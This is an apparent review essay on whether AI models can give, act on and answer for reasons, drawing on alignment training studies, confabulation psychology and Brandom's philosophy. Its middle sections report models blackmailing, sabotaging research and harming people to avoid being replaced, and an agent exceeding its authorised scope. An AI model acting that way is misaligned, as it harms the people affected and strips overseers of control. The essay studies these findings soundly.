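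The agent without reasons therefore got better results. Dargasz replies that the agent with rules still acted justifiably, because the judge who taught it was assumed not to know how long people could stay afloat. She also argues that what the other agent learned was tied to one particular map. Both points are fair, but another of her experiments counts against a fixed priority. Every run started with one person in the water and another blocking the bridge, and the person in the water had a set chance of drowning at each step. When that chance was 10%, the agent saved the person in 761 of 1,000 runs. At 30%, it saved only 413. It pushed somebody off the bridge about 450 times in both cases. The case for endangering a bystander weakens as a rescue becomes less likely to succeed, but the agent's rules did not account for probabilities.

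The agent and the judge could also share a rule but apply it differently. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it. The part of the agent that handled this rule had learned only from penalties for pushing people, so the agent walked onto the bridge behind them. Reading the agent's rules would not have revealed this difference.

### Principles written for a language model

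Developers of language models write principles in ordinary prose and train the models on them. In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that taught models the text of the company's safety rules and trained them to work through the relevant ones in a chain of thought before answering. To make training examples, researchers gave a model the rules along with each request it answered. They then removed the rules from the examples, so that a model trained on them had to recall the rules. Further training rewarded answers that followed the rules.

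Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more emphasis on the reasons for the rules. The company mostly prefers cultivating good judgement in a model to giving it clear rules. It keeps some "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, but tries to explain its reasoning throughout because it wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with it. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document runs to 84 pages and is addressed mainly to Claude. A spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways to use good judgement in new situations.

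No other reason can defeat a hard constraint, so in Horty's terms it is not a default rule. Most of the constitution instead gives Claude considerations to weigh, without fully ranking them.

Each reason the judge supplies in Baum's proposal gives the agent one rule that anyone can look up. Anthropic's reasons reach Claude through training, which adjusts a huge number of values in the network, and nobody can point to the one that makes honesty matter more than politeness. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the document. But the agent in the grid world needs somebody to label the morally relevant facts for it, while a language model can read a plain description of the canal and notice that a child is drowning, that Emma has a phone, and that she would forgive a missed lunch.

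### Training on reasons and training on behaviour

Anthropic's approach assumes that a model will behave better in new situations if it learns why to act a certain way, not only what to do. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed the model in invented situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases.

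They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar temptations and did not give in. The rate fell only to 15%. For a new set of examples, they told the model writing them to consider its ethics and values, then removed that instruction before training. The AI again behaved well in every example, but it explained why more often. Training on this set lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much text of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

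In another set of examples, the AI faced no temptations. Instead, a person asked for advice about an ethical problem and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. Training on these examples also lowered the rate to about 1%, using about one twenty-eighth as much text as the enlarged set of temptations. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

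These results support training on reasons, but the better examples may have differed from the others in other ways too. Rewritten answers may also be clearer, calmer or more consistent in character, any of which could help. The model might also have become better at recognising a test. Kutasov and colleagues report that the model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of its conduct, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to handle one kind of trap.

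*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment, which kept the examples of behaviour the same and changed only the reasons.

1. They took two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, before it had learned to hold conversations.
2. They trained one copy on documents that explained certain preferences among cheeses by the value of affordable things. The other copy's documents explained the same preferences by attachment to American culture.
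3. They trained both on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie.
4. They asked both about other subjects.

The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. What each copy learned from the conversations depended on the reasons it had read beforehand. The taught reason influenced choices that none of the training conversations had covered, so its effect went beyond the copy reciting it.

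They then tried the method on larger models acting as a company's email agent. The agent found out that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Training on documents explaining why an AI should not cling to its own existence, then on ordinary example conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on conversations that included written reasoning, as in the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, left the rates at 48% and 14%. This did not test OpenAI's full method, and the conversation-only training caught up in Qwen3-32B when it used far more conversations.

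Li and colleagues also compared reasons with extra rules, using three sets of principles that shared the same five core rules. The first set gave no explanation, the second explained the values behind the rules, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided the rules into many detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations did more to prevent what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. With the core rules alone, this happened in 20% of cases for the older Qwen model and 6% for the newer one. Subrules reduced these figures to 12% and 2%, and explanations reduced them to 2% and 0%.

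Knowing a rule's purpose makes the rule harder to misinterpret. A doctor who knows that the tetracycline rule protects children's teeth will not read it as a rule about cost. But the cheese experiment also shows that such training may involve little judgment. Each model adopted the reason it was given, and both reasons fitted the conversations equally well. The training did not require either model to evaluate whether low prices or American culture were worth caring about.

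### Scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict

Older tests of machine ethics often compared a model's verdict with a human one. But a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and sensible people disagree on hard cases. *MoReBench* (2025) therefore scores the reasoning, using a list of criteria for each case. As *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) explains, these cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly and logically, helps the person through the dilemma, and avoids harmful advice. For the drowning child, an answer might earn credit for mentioning the promise, putting the rescue first, and suggesting a message to Emma afterwards.

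Scoring like this is only useful if graders agree. *MoReBench* had two human experts grade answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 independently, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

They reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.75, which means they agreed on 87.5% of the criteria if they would have agreed on half by chance. People can therefore agree quite well on whether an answer makes a given point, even when they would disagree about what to do. The benchmark has 500 cases, each with its own list of criteria, so it relies on a language model for most of the grading. Its designers chose an accuracy measure that shows how this grader did on its worst category of answers rather than its average.

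A list of criteria can also miss good points its writers did not think of, so a low score may reflect gaps in the list. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* investigates this by having models write their own lists for 100 of the cases. The models include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and several much smaller ones. A grader checks how many of the human experts' points also appear in the models' lists, and GPT-5.4 then identifies the points found only in the human lists and those found only in the models' lists. The points found only in the models' lists are more interesting, since they might be irrelevant or might be ones the experts overlooked. But GPT-5.4 also wrote some of the lists, so it may be a poor judge of which of its own points are new.

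Neither test shows that a model bases its decisions on the considerations it lists. A grader might well have given full marks to GPT-5.2's principle about not swerving the car, which the model abandoned when the people ahead were women. A model may be better at listing moral considerations than at acting on them.

### Whether a machine can question its goal

Baum and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "implemented instrumental rationality", because the agent learns efficient means to ends that somebody else has written into its rewards. Many people think the same is true of every machine. SHRDLU's explanations ended with "because you asked me to", and one could argue that any machine's explanations must end with a goal set by its designers or users. On this view, a machine can judge the means to a goal but never the goal itself, and if it appears to criticise a goal, it does so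 only because of its training.

The argument treats an instruction, a training reward and whatever the trained system pursues as the same thing, though they can differ. A model can refuse an instruction because of something it learned in training, and it may have learned something other than what its trainers meant to reward. Even the agent in the grid world abandons its delivery to save a life. But it cannot assess whether the delivery or the rescue is worthwhile, or how much each matters. In one of Dargasz's maps, a person is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and the agent could take a slightly longer route to deliver the package on the way to the rescue. It goes straight to the person instead, because its designer gave moral obligations absolute priority over the delivery.

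The argument may also rule out people. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason only serves ends that the passions supply. If he was right, people cannot use reason to judge their ultimate ends, and machines lack nothing here that people have. Otherwise, it must be possible to criticise an end that came from outside, since people get their first ends from their biology and upbringing. They often do this by asking what the end is for, or by comparing it with other things they care about. Someone chasing a promotion may notice that she wanted it for the sake of her family, whom she now never sees. She didn't reason her way into caring about her family, but she has still questioned her goal. Nothing in the argument shows why a machine with many considerations to draw on could not do the same.

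Whether any existing model weighs reasons and questions its goals is a separate question. Models are trained on many passages in which people question orders, and Anthropic also trains Claude on documents about when to object. A model that objects to an instruction in moving terms might be reproducing this material. A learned objection can still rest on reasons, since most people who think slavery is wrong also learned this from others. But it must depend on the considerations the model cites.

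An experimenter could test whether an AI system connects a goal with its purpose by changing the facts of a case. Suppose an office agent's job is to stamp every form so that the archive can tell which ones have arrived, and the agent then learns that the archive closed last year. If it asks whether anyone still needs the stamps, it may have made the connection. But if it asks just as often when the archive is open, the question is only a habit. An invented office is better for this test than a famous dilemma because the training text is less likely to contain the answer.

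Changes that have no bearing on the goal should make no difference. In a test by Kutasov and colleagues, however, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, even though the name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong. The researchers suspect that with a different name the model was less inclined to play the well-behaved character it had learned in training, and fell back on how AIs act in fiction. To that extent, its restraint depended on which character it took itself to be playing rather than on what was wrong with sabotage.

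The stamping test concerns a goal that serves a further purpose. Testing whether a model can assess the values it was trained to hold is harder. Anthropic wants Claude to agree with its constitution, but agreement from a model trained on that document is weak evidence that it has judged the reasoning to be good. The models in the cheese experiment adopted whichever value their documents gave them. In a more revealing variation on that experiment, researchers could use equally well-written documents to explain the same preferences to one model by a sensible value and to another by a foolish or cruel one. If both values took hold equally well, the training would have instilled them without any assessment by the model. If the model resisted the bad value, it would be using other things it had learned to assess what it was being taught. Those other things also came from training, but people can't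 assess values independently of everything they have learned either.

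## Whether giving a reason changes what is done next

When the disk agent says that it deleted the folder because nobody had opened it for two years, the colleague learns why the folder was deleted, if the answer is true. She may also use the answer to predict future deletions, and expect the agent to spare folders that people still use. People rely on one another's reasons in this way all the time, although psychologists have found that those reasons are often wrong.

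### How well people report their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a series of small experiments on whether people know what influences them. In the best known, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and, in what was presented as a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

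Position was a hidden influence, in the sense used earlier for language models. Nisbett and Wilson also found false credit. They showed students a film while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on the students' ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. In another experiment, people read a harrowing story and said how much a certain passage had added to its impact. Others read the story without the passage and guessed what it would have added. The two groups gave very similar answers, and both were wrong. An outsider could therefore have supplied most of what the readers reported, much like the explanations that Mayne and colleagues swapped between models.

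Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The effect itself seems to be real. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* reports a field study in which consumers took an average of 129 pairs of chopsticks from the right-hand bin, 86 from the middle one and 66 from the left. The ratio of right to left was about two to one, a weaker preference than the one for stockings.

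*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists have misread the stocking case. On its account, introspection should tell us about the process of deciding, and psychologists faulted it for missing the causes of that process. A shopper could be well aware of comparing the stockings without knowing why the comparison came out as it did. This may be a good defence of introspection, but someone who asks for a reason usually wants to know what determined the choice, and the shoppers could not say. Position was a cause of the choice but hardly anyone's reason for it, since nobody thinks that stockings on the right are better made. The shoppers' mistake was to find a difference in quality where there was none.

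Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when every later sign of suspicion was counted. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made with as much detail, feeling and confidence as their real ones. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first picked, so they had retained some trace of their original choice.

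Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed that the effect was real, which would count against the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it. But choosing between strangers' faces matters little, and people may keep better track of decisions they care about.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech, and each half sees the opposite side of the visual field. Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to one patient's left half and a snow scene to his right half. The patient's right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a picture of a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient said the claw went with the chicken, and you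 need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* describes a patient who stood up after his right half read a command to do so, and explained that he had needed to stretch.

On the usual account, the speaking half of the brain knew nothing of the snow or the command and made up a reason. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reports that later findings have weakened this account. Patients can say aloud whether and where something appeared on either side of the visual field. Early patients who said they had seen nothing may have meant that they could not name what they saw. There have also been few such patients, and they differ in how much the surgeons cut and how much information still crosses between the halves. This leaves open how much the patient knew when he gave his answer about the shed, though it does not make the answer true.

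### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Much human judgement rests on unspoken intuitions, which people hide by inventing reasons afterwards. We accept a judge's stated reasons without asking for a full account of what happened in her brain. On this argument, we should not ask for a full account of what happens inside a machine either.

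John Zerilli later proposed a standard that both could meet. A machine's explanations should let people predict its decisions much better than chance, and at least as well as human decision-makers' explanations let people predict theirs. Mayne and colleagues have since measured the first part for language models. The second part requires measuring people in the same way, and in 2022 the philosopher Uwe Peters knew of no study that had compared the two.

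The argument works against anyone who demands an exhaustive account only from machines. It does not show that machines explain themselves as well as people do, because both can be unreliable without being equally unreliable. Peters points out that Zerilli and colleagues make this kind of mistake when they infer, from the fact that people are often wrong about their motives, that human decisions are no more transparent than a machine's.

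### Living up to a stated reason

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), Peters accepts that people often get their reasons wrong, but argues that the double-standard argument overlooks what people do after giving a reason.

1. Someone who gives a reason takes on a commitment to think and act in ways that fit it.
2. Other people expect this and criticise her if she does not.
3. She therefore tends to regulate herself so that her later decisions match what she said.
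4. Her stated reason becomes a better guide to her conduct, even if it was false of the decision she was explaining.
5. An AI explanation system has no such influence on the model whose decisions it explains.

Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, when she really rejected him because she disliked his manner. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will complain that she is inconsistent. To avoid this, she may start actually considering experience when she makes decisions. Her explanation of the first rejection is still false, but it now helps predict her later decisions.

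Peters takes this idea from work on self-knowledge by the philosopher Victoria McGeer and others. McGeer holds that people partly make their reports about their own minds true, as well as detecting and reporting beliefs and desires they already have. Someone who says she believes the archive matters has to affirm it when asked, object when others deny it, and treat the archive with care. Children learn to make their actions match their words, as well as to describe their actions accurately, which makes them easier to live and work with. In Anscombe's shopping example, the detective's list records what the shopper does, while the shopper's own list guides it. A reason that starts as a record can likewise become a guide.

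*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) provides some experimental support for this. The researchers repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them the same pairs again. People chose the same face as before in 93% of the ordinary pairs, but in only 57% of the pairs where the experimenter had swapped the photographs. When they had not noticed the swap, they chose the same face 44% of the time, so more often than not they now preferred the face they had originally rejected.

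The effect extends to politics. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people at a Swedish university use a tablet to rate how much they agreed with policy statements. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the others also had to explain them. Participants accepted about half of the reversals as their own opinions.

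People who accepted a reversal and only confirmed it shifted their later ratings by about 17 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had corrected a reversal. Those who argued for it shifted by about 26. A week later, 41% of the opinions behind accepted reversals were still on the other side of the scale, compared with 12% of the opinions that the tablet had not changed. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. They assigned people to the two groups at random, but the comparison covers only those who accepted a reversal. In the first experiment, people who had to explain themselves corrected slightly more of the reversals, so those who accepted one may have been easier to sway.

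These experiments show that people stick to a position after defending it, but Peters needs evidence that they also stick to the reasons they gave. Someone who defends a policy because it would save money may still support it a week later without being guided by that reason. To find out whether she is, an experimenter would have to ask her about another policy that also saves money, or tell her that the first one doesn't. Peters argues more indirectly that people would accuse one another of inconsistency far more often if stated reasons did not guide conduct. But such complaints might also be rare because few people check.

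Self-regulation also has a drawback. Strandberg's participants became more consistent with what they had said by moving away from their original views. If the recruiter turned the man down for a good reason that she could not put into words, acting on the worse reason she gave in later decisions would make her a worse recruiter.

Peters's claim about machines concerns systems like LIME, in which one program estimates what influenced another. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation system reports that the model uses age, because the two are correlated in the records. The report will be wrong about every case that doesn't fit this correlation, and will stay wrong until a programmer notices. Peters thinks it would make little sense to let the explanation system correct the model, because people use complex models to find patterns that simple explanations leave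 out. He worries that users will trust a machine's reasons because they assume it will try to act in line with them, as they could rightly assume of a person. He argues in *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) that such explanations can still provide public justifications for what opaque systems conclude.

### What could bind a language model

In a language model, the same network writes the explanation and the next command, and the explanation becomes part of the text it uses to produce that command. A stated reason can therefore affect what the model does next, at least for as long as it stays in the text.

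In 2025, Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. Its opinion moved towards the side it had argued for, and moved further when the instructions appeared to let it choose which essay to write. This resembles what happened to the Swedish participants. The essay's content alone would not explain why the appearance of choice mattered, though any passage praising or condemning Putin might have affected the model's next words. The model may have been imitating people, who tend to stand by what they have freely said. Its own words would still have influenced it in that case, but this would not show that it regarded itself as committed.

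Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues tested the influence of the text more directly in the same year. They asked models a question with two possible answers, passed on advice from another model, and let them answer again. The researchers showed the models their first answer on some trials and hid it on others. Models kept to their first answer more often when they could see it, but this was an answer they had given, not a reason for it.

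An experimenter could test whether a model is keeping its word or just following any statement in its transcript by varying who gave the reason. Suppose the disk agent has said that it deletes only folders nobody has opened for a year. In a second version of the transcript, a different agent says so. If the statement affects the next deletion equally in both versions, the disk agent is treating it as information or an instruction. If the statement has more effect when the disk agent made it, the agent is doing something closer to Peters's self-regulation.

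An experimenter could also adapt Johansson's card trick by writing a false reason into the agent's earlier reply. Lindsey did something similar when he inserted the word "bread" as Claude's answer, and Claude usually disowned it. Most of Johansson's participants did not notice when the faces were swapped, but they could have preferred either face, while "bread" was plainly out of place.

### Words and deeds

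Other researchers have asked whether models do what they say they would do. In 2025, Ruoxi Xu and colleagues wrote pairs of questions. One question asked for a model's opinion or values, and the other described a situation where it had to act on them. They found widespread mismatches across models and subjects. The same year, Hua Shen and colleagues reported similar gaps between the values models professed and the actions they chose in situations set in a dozen countries. In both studies, the models chose between written descriptions of actions, so their choices may not match what an agent does when it can run commands.

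Mismatches between separate conversations are also weak evidence against self-regulation. When GPT-5.2 broke its own rule about not swerving the car, its first answer was not in its context, so it was like a person who had forgotten giving the reason. A fairer test would present the second case in the same conversation, directly after the model's explanation. A model that followed its rule there but broke it in a new conversation would be regulating itself only while the reason was in its context. A model that broke the rule in both would fail Peters's test outright, unless it noticed the conflict and withdrew the reason.

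Developers of agents that work on real systems need to know what the agents do over a whole task. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent can correctly describe the limits of its task and give good reasons for respecting them, but those reasons may have little effect on the fortieth command it runs. Asking the agent about its limits will not reveal this, so developers have to examine the commands.

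### Pressure and argument

Someone who gives a reason should not have to stick to it whatever happens. If the colleague only asks "Are you sure?", the disk agent has no grounds to change its mind about whether the folder was unused. If she says that the log is faulty and that she edited the folder this morning, it has grounds to. An agent that kept its reason after the bare question but dropped it after the new information would be treating it as a reason. An agent that gave way both times would be trying to please her, and one that never gave way would be stubborn.

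In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three models, including GPT-4o, on their answers to questions in mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers to fit the challenge in 58% of cases. About three quarters of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, so changing answers often is not always a fault. But the models were most likely to abandon a right answer when the challenge included citations, which suggests they were responding partly to how an argument looked.

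Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi found that a model was more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it in reply to the model's answer than when the researchers presented both positions side by side and asked which was better. The model could therefore judge the argument better when comparing two positions than when responding to a challenge to its own answer. Detailed reasoning also persuaded models more, even when its conclusion was false. Kumaran's group similarly found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, though the same models could also keep an answer because it was their own.

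These models are old, and developers have since tried to make their successors agree less readily, so the rates may have changed a good deal. The tests also stop too early to show whether accepting a reason changes what a model does later. Once the disk agent has accepted that the log is unreliable, it should stop relying on the log for the next folder too. If it apologises and then deletes another folder on the same evidence, it has changed only what it says about the first deletion.

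### When the conversation ends

Strandberg's participants could come back a week later with changed opinions, even if they had forgotten the experiment, because arguing had changed something in them. Ordinary use does not change the numbers in a language model's network. Unless some software has saved the conversation in which the colleague complained, the agent will start its next job with no trace of having promised to check edit times. Other copies of the agent, running in other offices at the time, never had the promise in their text.

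An AI agent can lose some of its earlier reasoning before a conversation ends. A network can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the surrounding software often replaces earlier parts with a summary. The summary might include that the agent deleted a folder because it was unused, but omit that the agent later took back its claim that this was a good enough reason.

Developers can give an agent a memory by having software save notes and paste them into later conversations. A note such as "ask the owner before deleting shared folders" would work like a written resolution. It can guide the agent only if the software retrieves it at the right time and the model gives it enough weight against a new instruction to free space quickly. If the office had since replaced the model, the note would have the same effect on the new one, even though the new model had not made the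 resolution.

Training could make a reason last without a note, because it changes the network itself. The evidence is mixed on whether training what a model says also changes what it does. Xu's group found that training either one had only weak and unpredictable effects on the other. But Gurnee and colleagues improved a model's behaviour by training it to state ethical principles, and Kutasov and colleagues did so by training a model to give advice. In these cases the developers chose the words and did the training, so the models did not change themselves by giving a reason.

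A developer could bring a model closer to McGeer's picture by recording the reasons it gives in use, comparing them with its later decisions, and training it on the mismatches. Peters's fifth step would then be false of that model. But the developer would also need to check whether each reason was worth keeping. Otherwise, the agent that deleted a folder because of its size but said it was unused would learn to delete unused folders, including those that hold archived survey data.

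## Whether a machine can answer for the reasons it gives

Even if a developer trained the disk agent to act on every reason it gives, the colleague who lost her folder would also want to dispute the reason with whoever gave it, and have them defend it or take it back. Philosophers say that someone who can be asked to do this, and held to the answer, has answerability. They disagree about whether a machine could have it, and much of their debate draws on the work of two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom.

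### Claims as commitments

Sellars wrote in 1956 that calling a person's state knowledge places it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than giving an empirical description of it. When a nurse says that a patient has a fever, anyone can ask her how she knows. Nobody can ask this of a thermometer, even one that shows 38 degrees whenever a patient has a fever.

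Brandom built a theory of meaning on this idea. In his view, people understand a claim when they grasp what follows from it and what it rules out. For example, something made wholly of copper conducts electricity and is not made of aluminium. Someone who asserts that it is copper commits to accepting these consequences and to justifying the claim if challenged. The assertion also licenses hearers to repeat the claim and to refer anyone who doubts it to the original speaker. Entitlement is the right to a commitment, and a speaker can have the commitment without the right. A gambler who announces which horse will win has committed himself, but he is probably not entitled to the claim.

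In *Abstracts of Lecture Series and Individual Lectures*, Brandom (2025) describes how people defend claims with reasons for them and challenge claims with reasons against them. A challenger can ask for a reason or assert something incompatible with the claim. In his theory, two claims are incompatible if being committed to one prevents a speaker from being entitled to the other. People in a conversation keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom compares to keeping score.

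Suppose a human assistant had deleted the colleague's folder. She might keep score on him like this.

| What happens | His commitments | His entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He says that the folder was unused. | The folder was unused, so nobody was working in it. | She grants it for now, as people usually do. |
| 2. She asks how he knows. | The same. | It is in doubt until he gives a reason. |
| 3. He says the log shows that nobody had opened the folder for two years. | He adds that the log shows this and that it is reliable. | The log supports his claim, if it is good evidence. |
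| 4. She shows him an edit she made this morning. | The same, until he withdraws something. | Her evidence removes it. |
| 5. He admits that the folder was in use and says the log must be faulty. | He drops his claims about disuse and the log's reliability, and takes on two new ones. | Her evidence supports the new claims. |

After the fifth step, the assistant can no longer justify the deletion by saying that the folder was unused, though he can still offer the excuse that he checked the log. He should also stop relying on the log for the next folder. If he told the manager that the folder was unused, the manager can no longer take his word for it.

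The colleague's score may differ from the assistant's. At the third step, she might accept that the log entitles him to his claim but know it is false. In Brandom's analysis, she would credit him with knowledge only if she also endorsed the claim.

The disk agent could produce every line the assistant spoke. It could also make a claim about itself, that it deleted the folder because the folder was unused. People usually treat each other as entitled to such claims without asking for evidence. The colleague has less reason to grant the agent that entitlement, because models' reports of what influenced them are often wrong. But a speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, so the agent may still be making claims even if it has poor introspective access.

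### Following a rule and fitting a pattern

The score depends on rules about what follows from what, so Brandom has to explain how following a rule differs from merely behaving in a way that fits it. He rejects two simple accounts of the difference.

He calls the first one regulism, the view that people follow a rule by consulting a statement of it at every step. Ludwig Wittgenstein had already found the flaw in this view. Someone has to apply the stated rule, and if applying it takes another stated rule, someone has to apply that one too, and so on without end.

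On the alternative view, which Brandom calls regularism, following a rule just means behaving regularly. But if a rule is whatever pattern a person's behaviour shows, the person can never make a mistake, because anything they do becomes part of the pattern. Any finite stretch of behaviour also fits many patterns, as in the example of addition and quaddition.

On Brandom's account, people follow rules by taking part in a practice where each treats what the others say and do as correct or incorrect. Adults correct a child who calls a dog a cat, and she soon starts correcting other children. People can also challenge a correction, so being right takes more than getting approval.

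*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) retells two of Brandom's examples. In the first, a trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but it does not infer that the thing is coloured or that it is not green. Brandom thinks the bird is at most a measuring instrument. In the second, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child does not yet grasp the claim, because grasping it includes knowing what to do about it.

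Unlike the parrot, a language model can explain that red things are coloured and not green. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, but object that ChatGPT cannot stop when a light turns red, and that nobody can hold it responsible if it fails to. The point about stopping is weaker now that agents act on what they write. The disk agent wrote that the folder was probably safe to remove, and then removed it. Sparrow and Flenady base their main argument on the point about responsibility.

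### Why a machine's word might not count

Sparrow and Flenady argue as follows.

1. Asserting something is an action, and the speaker is responsible for it.
2. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs by themselves give nobody a reason to believe or do anything.
4. An output can justify a belief or an action only if a person vouches for it, and so accepts responsibility for it.

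Sparrow and Flenady say that nearly everyone who has considered the second step accepts it, and they add their own explanation, which is that we can hold someone responsible only if we can make sense of that person feeling remorse and deserving punishment. We tell remorse from irritation at the consequences by a person's face, voice and body. If a machine looks like a filing cabinet, we cannot tell real remorse from pretence. One objection is that people apologise by letter to strangers, though Sparrow and Flenady could answer that we know what it would be like to meet the writer. They admit that their explanation is controversial, but say their argument requires only that machines are not moral agents, whatever the reason.

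The third step still allows us to use a machine's output as evidence. Brandom accepts that we can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell. The colleague could likewise treat the agent's statement that a folder is unused as an instrument reading. But if someone doubted the statement, she could not refer them to the agent to defend it. Sparrow and Flenady borrow the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between excuses and justifications, and classify "the machine said so" as an excuse.

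The office's IT manager could vouch for the agent because its reports about folders have been right for months. Sparrow and Flenady think a good record can be enough, even if nobody can fully explain how the system works. A manager who vouched for the agent would have to answer for its mistakes. Sparrow and Flenady use the term "testimony gap" for the risk that people will become answerable for claims they never made and could not check.

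Vouching is harder when the agent explains its own actions. The manager can check a report about a folder by looking in the folder, but she cannot see there whether the agent chose the folder for its age or its size. She would have to run experiments to find out, so she cannot easily build a record of whether its explanations are true.

"Responsible" also seems to have two senses in the argument. In Brandom's theory, speakers are responsible for a claim in that they must justify it or give it up. The second step concerns moral responsibility, which brings in remorse and punishment. A seven-year-old can defend a claim about dinosaurs, and back down when shown a counterexample, long before anyone would hold her fully to blame for a serious wrong. Sparrow and Flenady point out that people feel shame over careless claims and that professions punish some of them. This shows that moral responsibility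 often accompanies assertion, but not that assertion requires it. They could reply that the seven-year-old can at least feel ashamed, but then their argument depends on feeling, which Brandom does not mention in his account of assertion.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, bases his case on rules instead. He defends and extends the original article's argument that language models do not understand language because they take no part in the practices that give claims their meaning. He says that adults who correct a child not only classify her sentence as wrong but also treat her as having taken on a commitment that she has to defend or revise. Developers who score a model's outputs, by contrast, only adjust which words it is likely to produce. He concludes that the model fits the pattern of reasoning without following its rules.

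Sambrotta considers three other descriptions of what a chatbot does when it seems to assert something.

- It speaks on someone's behalf, as a press officer does. He objects that in most chats there is no identifiable person who is responsible for what it says.
- It is partway to asserting, like a young child. He replies that it has not partly learned the rules of inference, but has learned a different kind of rule, about which words go together.
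- Its users are playing a game of make-believe, in which they treat its words as if somebody had asserted them. He finds this helpful, because it explains why the outputs seem so much like assertions.

He calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but leave nobody committed to anything.

This argument moves too quickly from how a model learns to what it has learned. Models learn mostly from text written by people who reason, so predicting that text well may require tracking what follows from what. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that research on models' inner workings makes it increasingly hard to hold that models merely imitate, though they add that the findings support this conclusion only when combined with a theory of understanding. A child's brain presumably also learns by adjusting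 connections, and describing only those adjustments would leave out her commitments too.

Sambrotta can still say that keeping track of rules is not the same as being bound by them. Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks that human feedback adjusts models to other people's norms, and that models lack the standing of someone answerable for a claim. But he calls this gap "architectural, not metaphysical", and accepts that a system with a different architecture could in principle close it.

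### The case for letting machines in

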